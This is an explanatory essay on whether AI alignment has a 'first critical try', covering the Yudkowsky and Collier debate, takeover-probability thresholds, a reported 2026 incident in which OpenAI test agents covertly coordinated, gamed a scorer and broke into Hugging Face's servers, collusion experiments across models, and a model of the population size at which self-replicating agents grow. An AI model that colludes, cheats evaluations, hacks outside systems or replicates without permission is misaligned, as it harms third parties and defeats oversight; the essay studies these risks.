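A commenter under *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* objects instead that if AI kills everyone, there will have been some moment when that became inevitable, but that pointing this out adds no information. Another commenter similarly challenged Yudkowsky by asking whether there is any extinction problem that people have more than one chance to solve. The commenter's test cases were an asteroid about to hit the Earth, global warming that continues for a very long time, and genetically engineered humans who turn out to be brilliant psychopaths.

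Yudkowsky accepts the asteroid as a one-shot problem. He thinks engineered humans could be one too, though a much easier one than AI. Warming would qualify if released methane turned the planet into another Venus, but he thinks ordinary warming is unlikely to kill everyone. These replies do little to answer the complaint, because the label still fits almost anything that could cause extinction.

Someone else in the discussion gives a more useful definition, in which a critical try is one that is likely to prevent further tries. An asteroid mission isn't critical if there is time for two, because engineers can watch the first one fail and change the second. A shield close to the Earth would be critical, because nobody could see how well it worked until the asteroid arrived. The asteroid is equally deadly in both cases, so describing a problem as "one shot" adds information that "extinction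 problem" leaves out about whether people can see the result of one attempt in time to make another.

Yudkowsky's own example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along much of its border from 1929. France expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest. The Germans got through faster than that in 1940, and France fell. Yudkowsky calls it a fallacy of composition to conclude that France had plenty of chances at the war because its soldiers had plenty of chances to fight German soldiers. He compares France to a shoe company, which can redesign its shoe many times but goes bankrupt only once.

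One commenter, relying on military historians, says the Maginot Line was meant to push the Germans into a single decisive battle, mostly in Belgium. It did so, and France lost the battle. Another commenter points out that Germany also had only one try and succeeded, so having only one try doesn't by itself make failure likely.

### The dispute over the 2025 book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test". Clara Collier's review *More Was Possible* (2025), in Asterisk magazine, argues that this claim depends on AI jumping so suddenly from subhuman to superhuman ability that studying today's systems can teach us nothing about the dangerous ones, an assumption the book barely defends. Collier thinks people will have more than one shot if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of the review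 that his arguments don't require a fast jump, but Collier disagrees.

A rebuttal, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, answers that the book is about a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. People might learn something from a weaker system that tried and failed, but they would still have no experience with one strong enough to succeed. Collier responds that this makes the conclusion true by definition. She calls taking over the world a "two-place function" because success depends on the world as well as on the AI. Biologists have told her that the bioengineering in such stories would need many slow experiments. She expects that across a wide range of abilities, AI systems will surpass human experts but still be unable to take over single-handedly. What happens in that range would depend on how people and other AI systems respond.

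Two other reviews question the book's confidence. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* says that one way of reaching the book's conclusion requires superintelligence to arrive in a world much like today's. The reviewer doubts this because weaker AI may have changed the world a good deal by then. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that people could first build an aligned replacement for human researchers, which would then solve the rest of the problem.

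The book's defenders deny that its story needs a sudden leap in AI capability. In the story, a company leaves an AI called Sable to think for sixteen hours, and Sable works out how to get past its safeguards. One defender says earlier models in the story had similar thoughts but were not yet clever enough to act on them. In a 2026 essay, Yudkowsky adds that even gradual progress may not leave enough time to respond. For example, German battalions crossed the French border one after another, but France couldn't study the first and rebuild its defences before the next one came.

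Collier is right that the book's certainty needs more support than this. Gradual progress gives people more chances to learn, but how much they learn depends on how long each stage lasts and how closely it resembles the next. Her argument is also mainly about one system winning alone. Several systems might win together in the range where none can win alone, so her objection does not refute the collective definitions of the critical point.

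### Four questions about one event

People who argue about whether there is a first critical try are often answering different questions, which can have different answers. They may be asking whether there is a first moment at which the AI population could prevail, whether any one decision causes that moment, whether failure would be irreversible, or whether anyone could recognise the moment when it came.

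Carlsmith's definition depends on whether AI systems "can" take over, which is a matter of probability. Suppose that, if the AI systems in each generation acted together, four successive generations would have a 1, 5, 20 and 60 per cent chance of taking over. Which generation is the first critical one then depends on how high the probability must be before we say that the systems "can" take over.

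| Cut-off for "can take over" | First critical generation | Chance that an earlier generation would have won, if each tried once |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | First | None |
| 5% | Second | 1% |
| 10% | Third | 6% |
| 50% | Fourth | 25% |
| 90% | None of the four | 70% |

The last column assumes that the attempts are independent and that a failed attempt doesn't change the next generation's chances. Someone who chose a cut-off of 50 per cent would treat the first three generations as safe, although there would be about a one in four chance that one of them would win if all three tried.

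People could choose the cut-off by deciding how much risk they will accept. If each generation has a one in ten chance of attempting a takeover, the risk of a takeover is 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 6 per cent for the four generations in order. A society that accepts at most 1 per cent from any generation would treat the third as critical. If the chance of an attempt were one in a hundred, none of the four would exceed the limit.

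The AI systems might have a cut-off of their own, since Carlsmith notes that the odds of success affect whether an attempt is worthwhile. If they would lose as much by failing as they would gain by succeeding, they would wait for better than even odds, which the fourth generation has. They would have less to lose if they expected people to replace them soon anyway. If the loss were only a ninth of the gain, they would try whenever the chance of success was above 10 per cent, so the third generation would act.

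A blurred boundary matters less when progress is fast. Cut-offs of 5 and 50 per cent are two generations apart, which is six years if a generation lasts three years but eight months if it lasts four months. The argument from probability is therefore strongest in the slow world that many sceptics expect. It also does not make the danger smaller, because a 60 per cent chance of losing everything is far worse than a 1 per cent chance, wherever we draw the line. Sam Marks describes the situation without a "first" try, saying that each level of capability brings some probability of irrecoverable catastrophe, and that people face a limited number of these levels before they either fail or hand over to AI systems that can manage the rest.

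With several developers, perhaps no single decision crosses the critical threshold. Suppose a takeover needs more than 100 units of combined capability, and three companies have systems with 30 units each. If each company adds 5 units in the same month, the total rises from 90 to 105. The last release crosses the threshold, but none of the three would have been harmful without the other two. People might also cross it by running more copies of systems they already have, or by drifting past a point of no return without anyone choosing to. The word "try" is misleading in such cases because it suggests that somebody decides to make one.

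A successful takeover is assumed to be irreversible, but crossing the line need not be. If the three companies discovered the problem in time, they could withdraw their new systems and bring the total back to 90. This would work only while the systems either accepted withdrawal or could not prevent it. People might therefore get several chances to notice that they had gone too far before a takeover.

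One participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay asks whether people would only agree that a system was superintelligent after it had taken over. AI abilities are uneven, so a system that was far better than humans at some tasks and worse at others might still take over. For a population of systems, people would also have to estimate how well the systems could work together and how strong the world's defences were.

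People can know that a boundary exists without being able to see how close they are to it. According to another participant, at least two people had worked out, before the Chernobyl disaster, how that type of reactor could explode in the conditions in which it did. The manuals prohibited operators from approaching those conditions, but the control panel didn't display the crucial measurement, which a computer in a separate building had to calculate.

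AI developers could make the same kind of mistake. Carlsmith expects many arguments for a system's safety, especially in the near term, to rest on the claim that it couldn't do some harmful thing even if it tried. Anyone who relies on such a claim to prevent disaster is already making a critical try with respect to that claim. A developer may therefore think it is relying on its AI systems being unable to do harm when it is in fact relying on their good behaviour.

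### Groups of people who could already take over

Collective definitions may also be too easy to satisfy. Armies could already overthrow their governments, and the people who run power stations and water supplies could cause a catastrophe if they all stopped working for long enough. If those groups have a decisive advantage over the rest of us, we passed a critical point long ago and hardly noticed.

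The objection is strongest against the correlation types of advantage, because a coordination advantage requires members who can act together, which rules out many large groups. But being able to act together doesn't make them likely to do it. A group could have a 90 per cent chance of winning if it tried and almost no chance of ever trying, so the advantage alone doesn't show that the group is dangerous.

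Barnett, in another comment under Barnes's guide, argues that people mostly obey the law because trade and compromise usually serve their interests better than theft or violence. He rejects the idea that shared values keep humans safe from each other, since criminal law would be largely unnecessary if everyone had the same goals. He expects AI systems with goals of their own to have similar reasons to stay within the law, and legal institutions to become more capable as smarter agents join them. He compares this to a society that gradually admits genetically engineered people, who take jobs in the courts and police as they get cleverer.

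Soldiers and engineers would find it hard to plot against us in secret, and other things protect us from them too. They have families among the people they would have to attack, and they need food and medicine that others produce. They also grow old, so no group of them could hold power for ever without recruiting successors from the rest of humanity.

Some of these protections may carry over to AI better than others. AI systems could gain from trade as long as people had something they wanted, and the law could deter them as long as somebody could enforce it. Both conditions become harder to meet as AI takes over production and policing. Copies of a model have no family ties to people, don't age, and may not need to find out each other's views before acting together. Barnett's engineered humans would still need a habitable planet, which AI systems might not. His comparison is a good reason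 not to assume that a powerful group will attack, but it gives less reason to expect restraint from a group that no longer needs people and has nobody to fear.

The comparison also suggests how to repair the collective definitions. We can ask what would stop a group from winning if it wanted to, and whether that obstacle would survive another few years of AI progress, as well as whether the group could win. The obstacle could change with each new generation of AI systems, whereas what would stop the world's soldiers has changed little in centuries.

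### Would lessons from small failures carry over?

The sceptics' hopes depend on learning from earlier systems. Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *High-level hopes for AI alignment* gives two reasons why this might not work. The first, which he calls the King Lear problem, is that good behaviour while others hold power is weak evidence of good behaviour afterwards, as the example of Bob the mock dictator illustrates. The second, the "first contact" problem, is that if AI systems collectively become far more capable than humans, methods that worked before may stop working. Karnofsky adds that this could happen if AI "just proliferates", without any further advance in ability.

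A population makes the King Lear problem worse. Developers can test a system alone many times and still not learn what it would do if it knew that every other system was ready to act. The failures people do see would come mostly from systems that misjudged their chances or didn't consider them, and those are the systems least like the ones people need to understand.

Safety training has already failed to carry over in much simpler cases. According to the 2025 book, companies began training chatbots in late 2022 to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. The training was in English, and in 2024 users were still getting around it by asking in Portuguese. The case shows how narrow a trained habit can be, but people found the gap and could fix it because nobody had lost control of the chatbots.

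One commenter under Yudkowsky's essay compares gradual AI progress to testing nuclear weapons when you fear that a big enough bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. Exploding a bomb with a tenth of the power, and then one with a fifth, doesn't make the full-sized bomb any safer. Small steps help only if the early ones somehow reduce the risk of the later ones. Physicists could learn more from the small bombs by measuring how quickly the fireball loses heat than by just checking whether the atmosphere caught fire. Similarly, researchers will learn more from weak AI systems if they can find out why those systems behave well.

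Marks also points out that AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are any good at it, which would warn developers and give them some chances to catch the deception and change their methods. Another commenter worries that a series of feeble takeover attempts could have the opposite effect, because companies might treat the attempts as ordinary security problems, the public might conclude that rogue AI is harmless, and later systems could study what went wrong.

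Kokotajlo expects several first critical tries during an intelligence explosion, because each generation of AI would help build the next and an aligned generation might produce a misaligned successor. If each try had an independent one in three chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 56 per cent over two tries and 87 per cent over five. If the tries all depended on the same question, such as whether ordinary training produces schemers, the total risk could stay close to one in three.

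He also describes how people could make a future first critical try less dangerous. They could make it less of a first try by running large, realistic tests that the AI systems can't distinguish from real use. They could make it less critical with monitoring, layers of backup, and payments that give AI systems a reason to cooperate, so that one failure need not be fatal. In a population, the backups would have to keep working even if many systems failed or rebelled together.

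The series of tries might also end. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence beyond some level could easily align its own successor. He doubts that a "country of geniuses" in a datacentre would necessarily reach that level. But he would count it a victory if such a country could keep the world stable and was wise enough to notice when it couldn't align the next system.

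## Whether AI systems join forces without being told to

AI systems can deliberately use their combined power only if they can coordinate. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart organised themselves and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI considers this the first known case of a group of AI agents mounting an attack that nobody had authorised.

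Two first-hand accounts came out on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from the research group Redwood Research. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation.

### How isolated agents found each other

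The messaging began during training. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note in an internal store of software packages, asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. An OpenAI team noticed some of the messaging in late May. On 27 June, staff following up a security alert found that agents were using the store as a message board, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

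On 4 July the agents used the store so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, which also erased the messages. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as OpenAI discovering the messages and shutting the operation down. According to OpenAI, however, the staff were repairing a security breach, and the leaders of the response did not yet understand how much the messages mattered. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to leave messages in the rebuilt store. The agents were persistent, but OpenAI had not yet made a determined attempt to keep them apart.

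The tests came from ExploitGym, which measures whether an AI system can use a particular flaw to break into software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 95 per cent of those involved in the attack ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

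Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Nobody told these agents to cooperate, but their training had probably encouraged it. OpenAI trains its models to work in teams using an official communication tool, and believes the habit spread to tasks where the tool was switched off. In rare cases agents had used improvised channels during training, and the training then reinforced that behaviour. The rate of serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply over one training run.

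### How they divided the work

According to Greenblatt, the agents had a general method of cheating on the tasks within four hours. But they believed that an automated scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, so they spent the following days looking for ways to make their cheating seem legitimate. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and this work did not improve their scores.

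The agent that started the board soon handed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger computation budget. This second agent divided the problem into projects, sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, and appointed some of them to recruit others. METR estimates that it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20 per cent on 9 July to about 5 per cent on 11 July, as other coordinators became busier. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work traceable to it. The group therefore had leaders but did not depend on any one of them. The second agent was not among the main organisers of the attack on Hugging Face.

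The agents also developed rules for working together. A shared file could have an owner, and any agent could call for a hold or veto a plan. When one owner went silent and its file disappeared, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and put a backup in place. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing important messages cryptographically.

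These rules often failed. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied. Another complained that a peer's programs were blocking its work and that the peer had ignored requests to pause them.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, and the next day agents broke into the company's servers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. About 700 agents took part in total. They ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

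METR used an AI model to classify the reasons 100 agents gave in their written reasoning for joining during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
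| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail. If they are roughly right, most agents joined because they expected to find something useful, and only about a quarter joined because another agent assigned them. The agents also had little reason to compete. A way to fool the scorer would be just as useful to the thousandth agent as to the first, so an agent that found one lost almost nothing by sharing it.

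### Agents that took risks and agents that refused

Some experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One volunteer tried to trigger a restart of its own system and never reported back. The others warned everyone not to repeat the test. Another agreed to an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours, until a peer told it that the result could save hundreds of others. An agent with a very large budget left agreed to end its run early, reasoning: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

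That reasoning makes the sacrifices less impressive. Many of the volunteers thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway because they had already seen the answer. The agent that invented one of the experiments cancelled its own version minutes before finishing because it decided the risk to its task was too great. Even so, METR found many agents doing work that could only benefit others, and did not notice any that tried to benefit from the group's work without contributing.

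Some agents declined to take part. OpenAI quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and another that recognised it as hacking and decided to stay out. Others set narrower limits. One refused to restart or delete Hugging Face's servers but kept using stolen credentials. When one agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first obeyed.

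Such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One stopped because it thought the next step would cause unauthorised harm, but carried on when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

METR also searched the agents' records for any agent that had considered telling a human. It found between three and six, but none of them did so. This weakens Drexler's hope that one honest system could expose a conspiracy, because the agents that refused to take part left the others free to continue. But some of them thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. An obvious reporting channel, and training to use it, might have changed the result.

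### A coalition, a single agent or a common shock

These agents were not trying to disempower anyone and were far from able to, so the incident can't show that a critical point had been reached. It is still relevant to some of the assumptions behind each definition.

This evidence most supports the view that a group able to act together could be critical. METR believes the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. A single agent could not have done some of the experiments, because other agents had to be there to learn the result after it had finished. However, the group never found a general way to fool the scorer, and METR can't say how much coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

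Goldstein describes AI systems developing joint institutions in stages, which might give people years of warning. But these agents had owners, vetoes and signatures within five days, and OpenAI did not connect their activity with the attack until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked them out. The agents were only cheating on a test, but a more dangerous group would also need these kinds of arrangements.

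Carlsmith's way of counting agents gives no clear answer. Most of the agents were copies of one model, but each began with its own task to pass, so they would count as many agents. Those that gave up their own chances to help the group behaved more like parts of a single agent. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents came from the same developer but ran a different model.

Some of the behaviour did not need communication. Other agents had started a separate message board about five hours before the main one, and two agents appear to have invented personal mailboxes independently. Impossible tasks gave many similar agents the same reason to look for a way round the rules, much like the common shock in the correlation view. Their separate searches then led them to each other, and their correlated behaviour quickly became coordinated.

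Sceptics of the idea of a first critical try can point out that people survived the failure and learned from it. OpenAI paused some of its training and began teaching its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. But warnings in May and June did not prevent the attack in July.

### How close it came to something worse

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says the capabilities of today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. It also gives reasons to think ordinary use is safer. The agents were running with reduced safeguards, and in later tests the company's normal set-up for ChatGPT cut their tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. However, it improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so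 they may do less well against a new kind of failure.

METR found that the agents tried hard to deceive the automated scorer but made very little effort to deceive humans. It did not investigate whether they would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, how their behaviour arose in training, or how effective the safeguards were. Neither METR nor OpenAI estimated how likely the incident was to become a catastrophe.

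Early on 12 July a large share of the attacking agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why they stopped. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, but agents went on attacking OpenAI's own systems until 19 July and gained full control of a research cluster.

METR's evidence also has gaps. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, which they believe cover a little over 90 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published account, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and it was one of the two models that took part in the attack. It made mistakes and often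 accepted an agent's own view of what the agent was doing. METR saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol was lying but could not rule this out.

### Similar cases elsewhere

*More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) describes another message board of this kind, a section of a public German wiki to which agents made about 17,000 edits in May and June 2026. The agents were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, and they used the wiki mainly to help each other with their tasks. The people who reported it believe it had no connection with the attack on Hugging Face.

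Another developer's models have done something similar. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites a UK AI Security Institute report on tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Copies of the model used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and used accounts that other agents had created. OpenAI's training is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

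### Meeting without a meeting place

Incidents like these are hard to repeat, so Tan and colleagues built a small game that isolates one part of the problem. Copies of a model take the same four-question quiz, and each copy's notes contain two of the answers. The answers are random numbers, so no copy can know them from training. The copies can write on a shared wiki, but it has no search function or list of pages. A copy has to type a page's exact title to read it, so two copies can share answers only if they think of the same title.

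The instructions forbid sharing answers or using anyone else's, and don't mention that the other players are copies. Tan and colleagues count how often a copy that lacks an answer finds it on another copy's page and uses it. With 16 copies, Gemma 3 27B did so in 73 per cent of opportunities and Qwen3-8B in 62 per cent. Copies of Qwen3-8B used the question's wording as the page title about half the time, which made their pages easy for other copies to find.

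The rule reduced collusion in 8 of the 14 models. Claude Opus 4.6 colluded in 55 per cent of its chances without the rule and never with it. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 hardly ever colluded, with or without the rule. More capable models did not collude more. The results support Carlsmith's suggestion that copies might be able to guess each other's choices without asking. However, the instructions told the models that anyone taking the quiz could edit the wiki, and cheating in a quiz is very different from planning a takeover.

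### Do models from different developers cooperate?

Tan and colleagues also mixed Qwen3-8B, from Alibaba, with Google's Gemma 3 27B. If mixing made no difference, an evenly split group of 16 would collude in about 68 per cent of its chances, based on an average for the two models. Mixed groups colluded less often than such averages. The two models tended to produce different titles, so copies of each model mostly found one another. This supports using varied systems to make coordination harder, at least when the systems have nowhere obvious to meet. A board that anyone can browse removes much of that obstacle, and GPT-5.6 Sol agents easily joined one that the research model had started.

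*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested whether models would accept an offer to collude. The models played a bluffing game and a resource-sharing game in groups of four. The researchers offered a model either a private channel or secret strategic hints, and told it that this would be unfair to the others. A model that accepted then chose a partner, which could also accept or refuse. Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98 per cent of the time.

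The table gives the results for four models from different developers.

| Model receiving the offer | Accepted the channel | Formed an alliance with it | Accepted the hints | Formed an alliance with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 30% | 100% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 23% | 100% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 usually chose Claude as their partner for the hints, and Claude always refused. Gemini nearly always chose GPT-4.1, which accepted. Models from different developers could therefore form alliances easily, but one model's refusals blocked most of the alliances that depended on it.

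Claude's refusal weakened when the researchers described the same tools without calling them unfair. It then accepted the channel every time and the hints about half the time. When the researchers no longer told the models to maximise their points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100 to 14 per cent, though it still always accepted the channel. Because the researchers supplied the means of colluding and asked each model to choose a partner, the experiment measures willingness to join an alliance and gives little evidence of whether models would start one themselves.

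*Colosseum* (2026) tested this more directly by giving two agents a secret channel but no instruction to collude, and comparing the results with a set-up in which all the agents talked in public. In about 58 per cent of the models tested, the pair gained at least some advantage over the other agents. This is weak evidence, because about half of the models would pass this test by chance if the channel had no effect. When a judge model rated the agents for collusion, only about 11 per cent of the models showed a clear increase, compared with 79 per cent when the agents were told to collude.

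### When agents fail to cooperate

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports both unprompted collusion and failures of teamwork among Claude models. In one experiment, three to eight agents sold the same product, each aiming to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and those without one still colluded by matching each other's publicly listed prices to the penny.

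But the same similarity could make them fail together. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate, the agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment. In another test, agents sharing a system that could run only a limited number of jobs flooded it with requests, and in one run it accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million.

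Teams of agents that were told to work together often did badly. Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a computer game in 12 hours, and every game was poor. Agents running two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed hundreds of conflicting changes, most of which never made it into the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided such conflicts mainly by hardly touching each other's work. Only Sonnet 5 both shared its work and got most of it accepted.

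Groups also struggled to pool what their members knew. Anthropic gave four agents a choice between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also knew something the others didn't, and together these extra facts pointed to the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. A coalition with this weakness could misjudge its chances of success even if its members had all the necessary information between them.

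The sharpest conflicts arose when agents had incompatible instructions. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The copies assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began disabling one another's accounts and killing one another's programs. Most runs with the two older models ended by force or were never settled, but 98 per cent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked out the others.

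In the OpenAI incident, one agent's success would have helped the rest, but only one of these three agents could get what it wanted. A takeover would probably involve both situations, because agents with separate goals might all gain from escaping human control and then have to divide up the computers, energy and land. The fights among the older models suggest that a dispute over these resources could break up a coalition, but Mythos 5's truces suggest that such disputes may protect humans less as models improve. In many of the truces, the agents also asked for a human to step in, which none of the agents that attacked Hugging Face is known to have done.

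## Whether danger jumps at a certain number of systems

Agents that work together may still be too few to do serious harm. The danger could rise steadily as more of them join, or it could jump at a critical population size, below which a group shrinks or fails and above which it grows or prevails. If such a size exists, people could pass it just by running more copies of an AI model they had already tested.

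### How a population of agents might grow

In 1932 the ecologists Allee and Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone when their water contained colloidal silver, which is poisonous to them. Some species depend on cooperation so heavily that groups below a critical size die out and larger ones grow. Biologists call this a strong Allee effect. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, ask whether populations of AI agents could behave in the same way.

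The concern is agents that deploy more agents without permission. They might steal the credentials that customers use to run a company's model, or hack into computers and install a model whose weights anyone can download. They might also copy their own weights to outside servers, or recruit systems already running. A new system counts as a member of the population only when it can help add more members, so a stolen copy of the weights that nobody is running does not count.

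The theory uses six quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *N* | Number of agents in the population |
| *q* | Chance that one agent working alone succeeds in an attempt to add agents |
| *p*(*N*) | Chance that a joint attempt by *N* agents succeeds |
| κ (kappa) | Average number of agents that a success adds for each agent taking part |
| μ (mu) | Share of the population that disappears during one attempt, for example because people shut agents down or their budgets run out |
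| β (beta) | How quickly a joint attempt's chance of failure falls as the group grows |

Suppose first that every agent works alone. *N* agents make *N* attempts, which add κ*qN* agents on average. Meanwhile, the population loses μ*N* agents, so the expected change is *N*(κ*q* − μ). The population grows if *q* is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if it is smaller. For example, if each success adds one agent and a fifth of the population disappears during each attempt, agents need a success rate above 20 per cent for the population to grow. This threshold is the same for ten agents and ten million, because gains and losses are both proportional to the population.

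Now suppose the agents make one joint attempt. If it succeeds, it adds κ*N* agents, as it might if a single break-in gave every member access to new computers. The expected change is *N*[κ*p*(*N*) − μ], so the population grows when *p*(*N*) exceeds μ/κ. If larger groups succeed more often, a group too small to grow could start growing once members are added, even if no member becomes more capable.

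### Deriving the critical size

To find the critical size, we need to know how *p*(*N*) rises with *N*. Crawley and Tanaka picture a break-in as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. They assume that each extra level of depth succeeds in a fixed fraction of the cases that would otherwise have failed. But each level also multiplies the number of paths to explore, so the chance of failure falls only slowly as the agents do more work. They also assume that the amount of useful work is proportional to the number of agents. If a group of N_ref agents succeeds with probability p_ref in a test, then

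*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(*N*/N_ref)^(−β).

Doubling the group multiplies its chance of failure by 2^(−β). At the critical size, the chance of success is exactly μ/κ, which means that

(*N*/N_ref)^β = (1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ).

Raising both sides to the power 1/β gives the critical population size:

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β).

The formula requires κ to be greater than μ. Otherwise losses would equal or exceed gains even if every attempt succeeded, and no population could grow.

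In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents, which succeed 10 per cent of the time. They would need to succeed 20 per cent of the time to replace their losses, and β is 0.035. The fraction in the brackets is 0.90/0.80, or 1.125. Raising this to the power 1/0.035 gives about 28.9, and multiplying by 16 gives a critical size of about 463 agents.

The next table gives the formula's results for other group sizes, assuming that κ is 1 and μ is 0.2. These values mean that a successful attempt adds as many agents as there were before, and that a fifth of the agents disappear during every attempt.

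| Agents working together | Chance that a joint attempt succeeds | Average change in the population per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | −10.0% |
| 100 | 15.6% | −4.4% |
| 463 | 20.0% | None |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | +2.1% |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | +8.2% |

The population tends to fade away below 463 agents and to keep growing above that number. The agents' abilities don't jump at this threshold. Each doubling of the group adds only about two percentage points to its chance of success, both below and above 463.

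The threshold is also inexact, because the formula describes averages. By chance, a group below it may still grow, and a group that passes it may still die out. Under the table's assumptions, a group of 300 has about a 19 per cent chance of growing to 540 on its next attempt, which would take it past the critical size. A group of 500 has about an 80 per cent chance of shrinking to 400.

### When the threshold moves or disappears

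The critical size is very sensitive to β. Crawley and Tanaka estimated β from OpenAI's published results for one, four and 16 agents on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can produce a working attack on a known software flaw. The estimates ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. The critical size in the example would be about 1,800 at the lowest estimate and about 90 at the highest.

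Each estimate comes from only three group sizes, and the test doesn't require agents to add members to a population. Crawley and Tanaka therefore treat the estimates only as a check that their theory is consistent with the data. They also cite research on software tasks in which success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024. This supports the idea that large groups keep improving, but it doesn't show the point at which they would start to grow by themselves. The theory predicts that a threshold can exist but doesn't show that any real population is near one.

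The threshold also depends on how well large groups work together, how many computers they can find and how hard people try to stop them. Each case in the table changes one assumption of the 463-agent example. Crawley and Tanaka worked out the cooperation cases, while the others apply their growth equation to invented figures, again with κ starting at 1.

| Change to the example | When the population grows |
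|---|---|
| None | Above about 463 agents |
| Agents duplicate some of each other's work | Above about 1,714 |
| Total useful work levels off because of a communication bottleneck | Above about 550 |
| Extra agents eventually get in each other's way | Only between about 761 and 2,610 |
| κ falls steadily to zero at 20,000 agents as computers run out | Only between about 570 and 4,800 |
| People shut agents down faster, raising μ from 0.20 to 0.25 | Above about 2,900 |
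| People raise μ to 0.30 | Above about 21,000 |
| μ starts at 0.20 for 16 agents and rises by 0.01 with each doubling | Above about 30,000 |
| μ rises by 0.02 with each doubling | Never |

A bottleneck could arise if all messages went through one coordinator, or if one system checked every result. In the example, the bottleneck raises the critical size only slightly. But if β were below about 0.026 instead of 0.035, useful work would level off before the group could replace its losses, and there would be no threshold because no population of any size would grow.

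Congestion is worse for the agents because each new member eventually reduces total useful work. A population that started with 1,000 agents would then tend to grow to about 2,610 and stop. However, the agents could avoid this by leaving some members idle or splitting into separate groups. Crawley and Tanaka therefore think the congestion case applies only where nobody can avoid the overcrowding.

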